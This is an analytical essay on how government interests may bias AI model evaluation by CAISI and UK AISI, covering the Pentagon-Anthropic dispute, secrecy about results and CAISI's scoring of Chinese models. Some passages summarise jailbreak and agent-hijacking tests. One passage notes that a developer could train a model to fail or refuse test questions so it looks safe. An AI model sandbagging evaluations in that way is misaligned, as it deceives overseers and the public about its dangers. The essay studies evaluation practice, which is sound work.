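An organisation chart is often enough to prove that an evaluator has an interest in the result. Proving bias requires repeating the work or comparing how the evaluator treats similar models, and proving capture requires a pattern of decisions. Politicians can also capture an evaluator. An institute that reported whatever the president's staff wanted would be no more independent than one that did the same for developers.

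### Five roles

A government can have several interests in the same model:

| Role | American example | Likely pressure on a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Promoter of the industry | The Commerce Department wants American AI to dominate world markets | Towards reassurance, especially before a launch |
| Customer | Agencies buy models for office staff and soldiers | Towards reassurance about models they rely on, though they may count refusals as faults |
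| Security service | The NSA can use a model's hacking ability itself | Towards an accurate measurement that stays secret |
| Rival of other states | The administration wants to stay ahead of China | Towards leniency for American models and severity for Chinese ones |
| Opponent in a dispute | The Pentagon and Anthropic have been in court since March 2026 | Towards severity for Anthropic's models |

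The first role is part of CAISI's job. When Lutnick renamed the centre in 2025, he said it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, has an even more awkward combination of roles. It began deploying Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026, according to news reports that Judge Rita Lin cited in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court at the time. In June, Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA's director the main say over which models the government treats as covered frontier models. O'Brien's (2026) Associated Press article *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, who called this a "dangerous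 precedent" that could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies such as Anthropic. Nobody has shown that the NSA has used the policy this way.

Readers can allow for a bias that always runs in one direction, as shoppers do with advertising. The government's interests are harder to correct for because they conflict. A harsh finding about an Anthropic model might reflect the court case, and a mild one might reflect a wish to sell American AI abroad, though either finding might also be right.

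### Where an interest can enter

Officials can get a convenient result without falsifying a score, because they make many choices before and after the test. For example, they choose which risks to test for, and leaving out a risk rules out a bad finding about it.

Officials also choose which models to test and how thoroughly. Suppose each test wrongly flags a safe model 5% of the time, and the errors are independent. A safe model has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm in two tests, and about a 40% chance in ten. If officials ordered ten tests for a company they distrusted and two for its rival, the distrusted company would be more likely to look dangerous even if both models were safe and every tester were honest.

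The choice of comparison can change how a result looks. The exploit code that Fable 5 wrote seemed less alarming once Anthropic reported that weaker models could write it too. The choice also matters when CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones.

Officials have even more freedom in how they word results. After UK AISI's first test of Claude Mythos Preview, an official could truthfully have written either that the model usually failed to take over the practice network or that it was able to take over the whole network.

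The effect of a finding depends on when officials report it and how they follow up. A warning a week before a launch might stop it, while the same warning a month later might only embarrass the company. Officials then decide whom to tell and how hard to press, and in June they pressed harder over Fable than over GPT-5.6.

Finally, the government chooses who runs the testing body, and in 2026 it did so repeatedly.

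### CAISI's directors

In April 2026, the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, then replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that Burns had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job, and lost it after four days.

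The Washington Post reported that the White House was behind Burns's removal. According to MeriTalk's summary, officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The Commerce Department's account is different. Mitchell reported in the conservative Daily Signal that the department chose someone else while Burns was still onboarding. A Commerce official said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

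These accounts disagree about whether Burns had really started, but Commerce gave no reason, so its account doesn't contradict the reported one. A government can reasonably worry that a former employee will favour an old employer, and the usual remedy is to give up any financial stake, which Burns had done. He had also worked for OpenAI, which isn't part of the reported objection. If the Post is right, the White House was more concerned about its quarrel with Anthropic than about ties to industry in general.

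Fall resigned in July, after three months. Commerce confirmed this to Axios, whose *Scoop* also cites an unnamed official as saying that his appointment had always been temporary. The department's April statement, which Mitchell quoted, called him "the next Director" and did not mention that the appointment was temporary. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head, and Commerce expected to name a successor within weeks. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre still had no permanent leader in November.

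Nobody has publicly linked Fall's departure to a test result, so it is poor evidence of bias. But an acting director who also runs all of NIST is probably less able to refuse a request from the White House. CAISI had lost influence before Fall left. The Indian broadcaster NDTV described it as "on the sidelines" of some of the administration's biggest AI decisions.

### Rival agencies

Much of what the public knows about who made those decisions comes from unnamed officials. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, published during the Fable dispute in June, described a worsening clash between the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Cairncross reportedly thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. A White House spokesperson said on the record that the two were working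 closely together.

Commerce and Cairncross were competing for the same role, though less openly. Fall and Cairncross each held technical meetings in Washington about the models. A tracking site, The Standing, lists Cairncross among the officials who told CAISI that month to stop publishing its assessments. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reported that Commerce led the technical talks with Anthropic, and that Cairncross's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the NSA also took part. One source thought this was far too many agencies for a single technical problem.

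Competition between agencies could improve the testing if they checked each other's results. The Treasury worries about banks and the NSA about spies, so each might notice something the other missed. But the reported quarrel was about who should be in charge and how fast to move. With so many agencies involved, outsiders also can't easily tell which one is responsible for a decision.

Officials can also have a personal stake in the result. According to Axios, Lutnick had been out of favour until he signed the letter restricting Anthropic's models, after which a senior official said of him, "He's fixing a problem. He's not being a problem." A politician who gains standing by acting against one model has some reason to look tough on the next one.

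In October the White House gave its AI portfolio to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Clayton would lead a task force with 120 days to analyse AI's risks and opportunities. Clayton's main job is overseeing the spy agencies, but the portfolio also covers AI issues that have little to do with spying.

### How the June order shrank

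Officials' interests also influenced the rules for testing. President Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI testing at an event with technology executives on 21 May 2026, but he cancelled the event because he disliked the text. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". He signed Executive Order 14409 without a ceremony on 2 June.

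Accounts conflict on what changed between the May draft and the signed order. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that the May draft would have required developers to submit models for review 90 days before release, given the government formal authority to evaluate them and imposed stronger reporting duties. But O'Brien reported that the administration's May plan had also been described as a voluntary collaboration, and that it wasn't clear how much the two versions differed.

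The 90-day figure seems fairly reliable, since LaCasse also reported it. The claim that the review was mandatory is doubtful. There were reports in early May that the White House was considering a mandatory review, and The Next Web may have confused that idea with the later draft. Several companies had also planned to send executives to the signing, which would be odd, though not impossible, if the order had imposed a duty they opposed.

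The Next Web calls Silicon Valley's objections decisive. Companies argued that compulsory testing would slow them down, put them at a disadvantage to Chinese firms and set a precedent for government control over releases. Trump's public explanation resembles the second argument, but he may have believed it already, so the resemblance doesn't necessarily mean the industry has captured him.

We can be more confident about his government's interest in promoting AI, because the White House stated it openly. On the day of the signing, it said it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models" because that would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". If the draft did allow 90 days for testing, the government cut that maximum by two-thirds before testing any models under the order.

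### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The best-documented case of a government's interests affecting a judgment about risk comes from a contract dispute. The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, since March 2025. That autumn it asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

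At a meeting on 24 February 2026, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said he would otherwise designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing goods essential to national defence, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat implied that the government needed a product that the first would label too dangerous to buy. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation.

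One of the laws the Pentagon used defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. In a four-page memo making the case, dated 2 March, the under secretary of war, Emil Michael, wrote that Anthropic's risk level had risen during the contract negotiation when the company insisted on its terms, and again when it began acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had identified no supply chain risk before 2 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, Michael emailed its chief executive about a possible deal and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

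The Pentagon had better evidence available, because it and outside cloud companies run their own security tests and evaluations before it approves a new Claude model for use. Lin noted that the government's record contained no discussion of this testing or explanation of why it would fail to catch hidden biases. By then the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

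The dispute also overrode ordinary purchasing decisions. On 27 February the General Services Administration suspended all Anthropic models from USAi, a platform for federal staff. CAISI had agreed to help evaluate models for USAi, but no test result could have prevented the suspension.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Lin ruled for the company on 26 March, before the case was fully argued, and again on 27 August, when she found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In Washington, however, the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals refused on 8 April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, citing the active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation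 by two votes to one.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion. Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked, and the two sides had argued over whether their contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted over an essential contract term, not to punish Anthropic for supporting AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

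Lin's ruling remained in effect alongside the Washington decision. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026), published on 20 November, said the court would probably agree to rehear it. The courts therefore haven't settled whether the Pentagon judged Anthropic fairly.

The Pentagon has a good argument as a customer. Thayer (2026), writing for the pro-administration America First Policy Institute, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of technology a mission depends on. Even Lin accepted that the department could choose any supplier it liked.

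A customer's idea of risk can be the opposite of a safety tester's. If a model refuses to help with an attack, UK AISI counts the refusal as a safeguard that worked, but a military buyer may count it as a failure. It is useful to know both whether a model might do harm and whether it might refuse an order, but a government will mislead the public if it calls both "risk" without saying which it means.

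There is no good evidence that this dispute distorted CAISI's tests. CAISI renegotiated its agreement with Anthropic while the lawsuits were under way, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers praised its safeguards in June. A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon fight was "completely unrelated" to the takedown of Fable. That official had an obvious reason to say so, but CAISI's reported praise is harder to explain if its testers were helping to punish Anthropic.

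### Britain's ministry for AI

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is also responsible for attracting AI companies to Britain. In February 2025, the minister Peter Kyle renamed the institute and, on the same day, announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services. That July he signed a memorandum with OpenAI's Sam Altman in which he sought the company's products as well as its investment and its cooperation with testing. OpenAI agreed to explore investing in British data centres and to share more technical information with the institute.

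The British government also has a clear interest in the result, but it differs somewhat from the American government's. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company, and Britain has no British-owned rival to OpenAI or Anthropic, so ministers have less reason to protect a domestic developer. They may have more reason to avoid offending foreign developers, who can build their data centres elsewhere and withhold their next models from UK AISI. Britain also has an interest in staying on good terms with Washington, which can influence whether American companies give UK AISI early access.

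The institute's publications don't suggest that it protects these companies. It published unwelcome findings about both Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A ministry that wanted only to please investors would have preferred to keep those findings quiet. The decision to leave bias out of the institute's work is a better example of where the government's interests may have had an effect, because ministers could make that choice without changing any result. It might also have been an honest decision about priorities.

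### Why a state might want the truth

A government has good reasons to want accurate tests. If it underestimates a model's hacking ability, attackers may get into its hospitals, power grids and military networks. A developer loses money if its model causes a disaster, but the government also has to keep the country running afterwards.

The American government has acted on this interest even when it was bad for business. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about it. In June the administration, which describes innovation as its "number one priority," took two American models off the market and delayed a third. A government interested only in promoting the industry wouldn't have made those decisions.

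Governments also know things that private testers don't. In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, began working with Anthropic to test whether Claude could reveal dangerous nuclear information. A private firm would struggle to do this alone because it can't lawfully see the secrets needed to check the answers. But a dispute with a company can threaten the government's advantage. After Trump's directive in February 2026, the agency issued stop-work orders to Anthropic and paused work that used the company's models. It is unclear whether this affected the nuclear testing.

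Courts and elections can hold a government to account. Lin could examine Michael's memo and emails because Anthropic sued and the government had to file its record. A company that buys a private evaluation doesn't normally have to explain its decision to anyone. But the case took six months to reach her August ruling, and few companies could sustain a lawsuit that long against their biggest potential customer. Voters can remove a government that hides dangers, but only if they find out about them.

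Even a government that wants the truth may not get it. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American intelligence agencies badly needed to know whether the country had weapons of mass destruction, and they wrongly concluded that it did. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that it had found no evidence that political pressure made analysts change their judgments. But it also found that they had worked in an atmosphere that did little to encourage doubt. AI testers could be in a similar position if they knew which answer their superiors expected, even if nobody asked them to alter a score.

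A government probably has the least interest in the truth about a model's dangers when the government is the source of the danger. One of the two uses Anthropic refused to allow was mass surveillance of Americans. A government that wants to use a model this way has little reason to measure how much harm that use could do, and the testing section of Executive Order 14409 doesn't call for such a measurement.

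### Knowing, hiding and using

Even a government that wants to know the truth may not want to share it. Suppose a model finds an unknown flaw in a widely used router. The government benefits from an accurate finding whether it tells the manufacturer, which will make hospitals at home safer, or stays silent so that its spies can use the flaw abroad.

American agencies have faced this choice before. In 2017 former officials told The Washington Post that the NSA had used EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, for more than five years before warning Microsoft. The agency understood the flaw well, but Microsoft didn't release a fix until March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the stolen tool. In May the WannaCry attack used it to spread around the world, disrupting about a third of England's health service trusts.

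AI testing could present the NSA with this choice much more often, because the models it examines are good at finding flaws. Executive Order 14409 offers some protection by setting up a clearinghouse to check newly discovered flaws and distribute fixes. The NSA helps coordinate it, but so do the Treasury, CISA and the national cyber director, who have more reason to want the flaws repaired. Their rivalry could help, provided they all hear about the same flaws. However, the NSA might discover a flaw by itself while testing a covered model, and outsiders couldn't know whether it had told the others.

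## Published and withheld results

If the NSA stays silent about a flaw, nobody outside the government can check whether it has a good reason. Secrecy does more damage to a non-binding review than to a binding one, because a tester that can only advise needs customers, journalists or legislators to put pressure on the developer, and they can't do that over a result they haven't seen. A regulator with the power to stop a release can do so without telling the public why.

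Publication also lets outsiders check the work. In July 2026 CAISI reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, a public test of how far a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Six days later, a joint report by UK AISI and CAISI gave the model 24% on the same test without explaining the difference, which is too small to change the model's ranking. Outsiders can see the discrepancy only because both scores were published, and anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2 and rerun the test.

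### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the story, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of them. The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. It expected CAISI to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

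The story relies on unnamed sources, and the White House spokeswoman whom the Journal quoted neither confirmed nor denied it. Without seeing the instruction, outsiders can't tell whether it covered every report or when it was due to end. There is little sign that the developers asked for it. OpenAI had called on the government to strengthen CAISI only a week earlier.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter on 26 June to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Budd (2026) asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on Chinese models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. He also read the order as letting the director of the NSA decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

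CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2 three weeks after Budd's letter. The report met the part of his request that concerned China, though nobody has shown that the letter caused its publication. In October the White House was planning to have three of CAISI's senior staff report to the two officials Budd had written to, which would give those officials more control over the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

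On 13 August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, asked the commerce secretary why CAISI had stopped publishing information on Chinese models' propaganda and censorship. CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation, in September 2025, covered censorship, but its 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 contain no censorship results. The June instruction can't fully explain the omission, because the V4 Pro report came out on 1 May.

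### A framework for invited readers

Officials finished the framework for the order's voluntary testing by 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House wouldn't disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August officials went through it with invited companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms among them. It quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world".

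Semafor pointed out that companies left out of the briefing would struggle to decide whether to opt in. Some of the briefing's contents soon reached the press. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported one exemption, which might explain why officials invited so few open-source developers. But a small developer can't safely rely on a news story to determine whether its own model is exempt.

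Supporters of both parties called for the framework to be published. On the day of the briefing, a group of senators asked the administration to work with Congress on a "clear public framework" (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). In September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right made a similar request, in a campaign led by the advocacy groups Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The campaign argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers, Stan reported. CBS News found the framework still unpublished on 10 September, as did Conner on 13 October. The White House doesn't appear to have released it since.

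By early December 2026, the public could read the executive order, NIST's summary of its testing agreements, several guides to evaluating models, and CAISI's reports on Chinese models. The framework, the cyber threshold and the agreements themselves were not public. NIST's news list shows no report devoted to an American model since the centre was renamed in June 2025.

### What CAISI reported about Chinese models

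The American government gains if Chinese models look weak, so CAISI's reports on them are a good place to look for bias. The reports are also detailed enough for outsiders to check.

The first, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, came out on 30 September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5 series and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the American models scored higher on nearly all of them, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

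NIST's presentation was less neutral than the tests. NIST announced that DeepSeek lagged behind American models in "performance, cost, security and adoption", although adoption doesn't measure how good or safe a model is. The same announcement warned that DeepSeek's products were contributing to a rapid rise in the global use of Chinese models. Use can be low and still grow fast, but NIST treated low use as a shortcoming and rising use as a reason for concern.

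CAISI (2026) reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro the following May. It put the model about eight months behind the best American ones, while DeepSeek's own figures implied about two months. To combine many tests into one figure, CAISI borrowed a method from exam marking called item response theory, which treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability and each task a difficulty, and

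P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

CAISI estimated the abilities that best fit all the results and put them on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, so if V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. CAISI got its estimate of eight months by matching V4 Pro to GPT-5, an older American model that performed about as well.

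The individual scores show where the gap comes from. This table combines a selection of them with scores from the later report on GLM-5.2:

| Test | Public questions? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 87% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing code) | Yes | 74% | 75% | 73% | 81% |
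| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 32%, partly estimated | 39% | 32% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 42% | 41% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | No | 46% | No result | No result | 79% |

V4 Pro was almost level with GPT-5.5 in mathematics but more than 30 points behind on three other tests, so the size of the lag depends heavily on how the tests are weighted. CAISI gave five subject areas equal weight, but its published results for V4 Pro include only one test each for cyber and abstract reasoning, so each of those tests counted as much as all three mathematics tests combined. CAISI says it chose its tests before seeing the results, which is a good safeguard against picking the ones DeepSeek failed, but one could still disagree with the mix it chose.

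CAISI also stressed that two of its tests used questions that weren't public. DeepSeek V4 Pro's weaker scores on PortBench and CTF-Archive are more likely due to those tests being harder, and so separating strong models from weaker ones more clearly, than to the model having seen the public tests' answers in training. GPT-5.4 mini, OpenAI's small model, did about as well as V4 Pro on SWE-Bench Verified and about as badly on PortBench, and both did badly on CTF-Archive, which is public.

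The report also states that V4 Pro cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. An agency writing to please American companies would probably have left this out. Seven months earlier, NIST had listed cost among DeepSeek's shortcomings.

### The GLM-5.2 report

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is more favorable to Z.ai, the model's Beijing-based developer, than NIST had been to DeepSeek. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when Z.ai released it on 16 June. Its general ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI also tried to hijack the model with 31 publicly known attacks while it worked as an agent, and none succeeded.

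CAISI also tried to get the model's best performance. It ran the mathematics tests with a special prompt from Z.ai, without which the scores would have been 5–10% lower, and it reproduced two of the company's published results to check that it had set the model up correctly.

Changes to the tests may explain some of the apparent fall in the Chinese lag, from eight months to six, between the two reports in the spring of 2026. For the second report, CAISI added ExploitBench and left out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly. The reports also cover different companies' models, which makes their estimates harder to compare.

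The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused during ten longer exploit-development tasks with no stated criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did.

A fair objection to this part of the comparison is that CAISI tested the models under different conditions. It tested the American models as their developers sell them, including any extra filters, but it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai might add to its online service. CAISI acknowledged that tests of that service might have given different results. Its method is right for judging what a criminal could do, because a criminal can download the model too, but it is less useful to a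 company that plans to buy access from Z.ai.

CAISI turned off the American models' filters for the ability tests, as evaluators usually do when they measure underlying ability. A reader who combined the two sets of results would wrongly picture an American product with the ability of the unfiltered version and the caution of the filtered one.

### Checks by other testers

UK AISI's results support CAISI's on cyber ability. UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were four to seven months behind closed models, and CAISI also put GLM-5.2 within that range, at four months. In attacks on The Last Ones, the 32-step practice network, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. UK AISI isn't a fully independent check, because it works closely with CAISI and belongs to an allied government, but Britain has no developer of its own to protect.

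Private testers' results were less uniform. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, found strong technical ability in areas such as reverse engineering and exploit development. The model did best on the narrower tasks. These results are compatible with CAISI's view that the model is capable but has weaknesses.

eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test by the security company Semgrep in which the American advantage disappeared. The models had to find a common flaw that lets one user of a website open another user's records. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that combines how many flaws a model finds with how often its reports are right. Two set-ups using Anthropic's Claude Code scored 37% and 28%. This doesn't contradict CAISI, because finding one kind of flaw is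 a different job from writing an exploit, but a defender who needs the first job done would learn little from CAISI's overall figure.

*GLM 5.2*, a results page from the benchmarking company Vals AI, ranks the model third of 60 on one test and 72nd of 122 on another. A tester could therefore make GLM-5.2 look excellent or mediocre by choosing which tests to run.

These outside tests mostly support CAISI's claim that the Chinese models trailed the best American ones, though not the exact number of months it gave. They measured ability, so they can't confirm CAISI's findings about safeguards. If CAISI biased its results in America's favour, it probably didn't do so in the published ability scores.

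### Whether officials withheld American results

A tester can be accurate about every model it reports on and still mislead people by reporting only on rivals. Before accusing CAISI of this, it helps to put its reports in order of date:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | The British and American institutes publish a test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| June 2025 | The American institute becomes CAISI |
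| 30 September 2025 | Report on three DeepSeek models |
| November 2025 | CAISI evaluates Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot AI, and later reports on it |
| 1 May 2026 | Report on DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| 9 June 2026 | The Wall Street Journal reports the instruction to stop publishing |
| 17 July 2026 | Report on GLM-5.2 |
| 23 July 2026 | Joint report with UK AISI on Kimi K3 |
| After 14 August 2026 | Entry on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 |

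NIST released two reports on Chinese models in July, after the reported halt, and more guidance in the autumn. In November, the Associated Press reported in an article carried by ABC News that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", which is wrong if taken literally. Officials may have lifted the pause within weeks or never applied it to Chinese models.

The June instruction also can't be why CAISI has published no report devoted to an American model. By then CAISI had operated under its new name for a year without publishing one, although it had completed more than 40 evaluations. The instruction may have stopped reports that CAISI was about to publish, but nobody has identified any.

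There are several innocent explanations. A developer that hands over an unreleased model expects confidentiality, and CAISI might lose access if it published without permission. Chinese open-weight models come with no such obligation. NIST also assigns the centre to assess foreign systems, so regular reports on Chinese models don't require a hidden motive. The centre is also small and may not have had time to write up all its work. ABC News puts its annual budget at $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and has reported staff departures.

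CAISI has published some results for American models. The GLM-5.2 report gives scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and its charts compare the safeguards of several American products with those of the Chinese models. Companies have also disclosed work with the government themselves. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic told the public about CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's filters. Google announced that it gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July 2026, according to Forlini.

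Confidentiality is a good explanation for CAISI's silence about unreleased models, but not about released ones. CAISI could test the public version of GPT-5.5 without OpenAI's permission, and did so for its GLM-5.2 report. But it has not published a report that focuses on an American product and describes its weaknesses at the same length as those of Chinese models. CAISI's reports use American models as the standard that Chinese models fail to reach, and American companies choose how to describe most of the flaws CAISI finds in their products.

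Since 2025, CAISI has published its results unevenly depending on the developer's nationality, which serves the government's interest in promoting American AI. There is no good evidence that anyone ordered this for that reason, or that CAISI has suppressed a serious finding about an American model. But outsiders would have trouble discovering a suppressed finding, and an honest agency has as much reason as anyone to remove that doubt.

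### How Britain publishes

UK AISI names the American models whose results it publishes. It reported Mythos Preview's cyber results on 13 April 2026, while Anthropic was still keeping the model from the general public. This is strong evidence that an evaluator can publicly report on an unreleased model despite confidentiality, at least if the developer agrees.

The institute has also published information that embarrassed it. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026), UK AISI disclosed the July incident in its own cyber tests on 4 August, the day the White House showed its framework to invited companies. The incident involved models from OpenAI as well as Anthropic. An institute that mainly wanted to protect its reputation, or its relations with the two developers, could have delayed the disclosure.

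UK AISI's openness has limits. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* is meant to give the public "accessible, data-driven insights", but its progress charts plot results by model release date, so readers can see that models are getting better at a dangerous task, but customers can't use the charts to choose between two products. When UK AISI and CAISI found weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards in 2025, UK AISI sent readers to the companies' websites for the details. Its findings on GPT-5.6's safeguards also appeared in OpenAI's system card.

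This practice gives developers control over the wording of the findings they would most like to soften. It may also have been a condition of the deep access that the companies gave the testers. No law obliges UK AISI to publish anything, so its better record depends on its managers, ministers and the developers' continuing consent.

### The case for secrecy

The best argument for withholding results is that some would help attackers. A report that included a working jailbreak would let readers copy it before the developer could respond. A detailed account of where a model's advice on biological weapons was correct would also help attackers. CAISI therefore keeps its sensitive biology questions private and publishes only how often, and in how much detail, models answered them.

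Even a score published without details can help a criminal choose a tool. CAISI's report, for example, shows that GLM-5.2 never refused to help in ten exploit-development tasks. A developer can add a filter to a model that it runs on its own servers, but nobody can patch copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded. This argues for more secrecy about Chinese open-weight models than about American closed ones, but CAISI has published more about the Chinese models. The counterargument is that criminals can test GLM-5.2 themselves in an afternoon, so publication mostly helps defenders such as hospital security staff, who probably won't run the test.

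A full report on an unreleased model could also expose trade secrets by showing rivals what the model can do, when it will be ready and how its safeguards work. If developers expected that, they might submit fewer models or less capable versions, and the testers would learn less. Most of this information becomes less valuable once the model is released, so protecting it is a better reason to delay publication than to withhold the results permanently.

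Tests can also lose their value when their questions are public. Developers train models on huge quantities of text from the internet, and a model that has seen the answers may look more capable than it is. A developer could also train its model to fail or refuse the questions that testers use, which would make a dangerous model look safe. PortBench is useful partly because CAISI has never released it, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether it is a fair test. In May CAISI promised to describe PortBench in detail later, but its July report on GLM-5.2 still described the test in only two sentences.

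None of these arguments justifies keeping the whole American framework secret. The tests that decide whether a model is covered may need to stay classified, since a hostile government could learn from them what the NSA can measure. But the rules about who can take part, how long the government keeps a model, who sees the results and how a developer can dispute them contain no exploit code. Officials could remove any sensitive passages and publish the rest. The companies at the August briefing included direct competitors, so the government had already decided that all of them could safely see the framework.

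### Between publishing and withholding

A tester can publish a detailed summary that leaves out the dangerous part. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, for example, describes the kinds of request, the number of attempts, the settings and the margins of error without printing the requests themselves. A summary is much less useful if it omits the model names or the method, because readers then have to take the conclusion on trust.

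Delaying publication makes sense for flaws that the developer can fix. Security researchers often give a company about 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish the details. A testing institute could do the same, and publish sooner if the developer repaired the flaw sooner. The deadline matters because, if the institute agreed to wait until everything was fixed, the slowest developers would be protected the longest. For an open-weight model there may be no repair to wait for, but a short delay could still give likely victims time to prepare.

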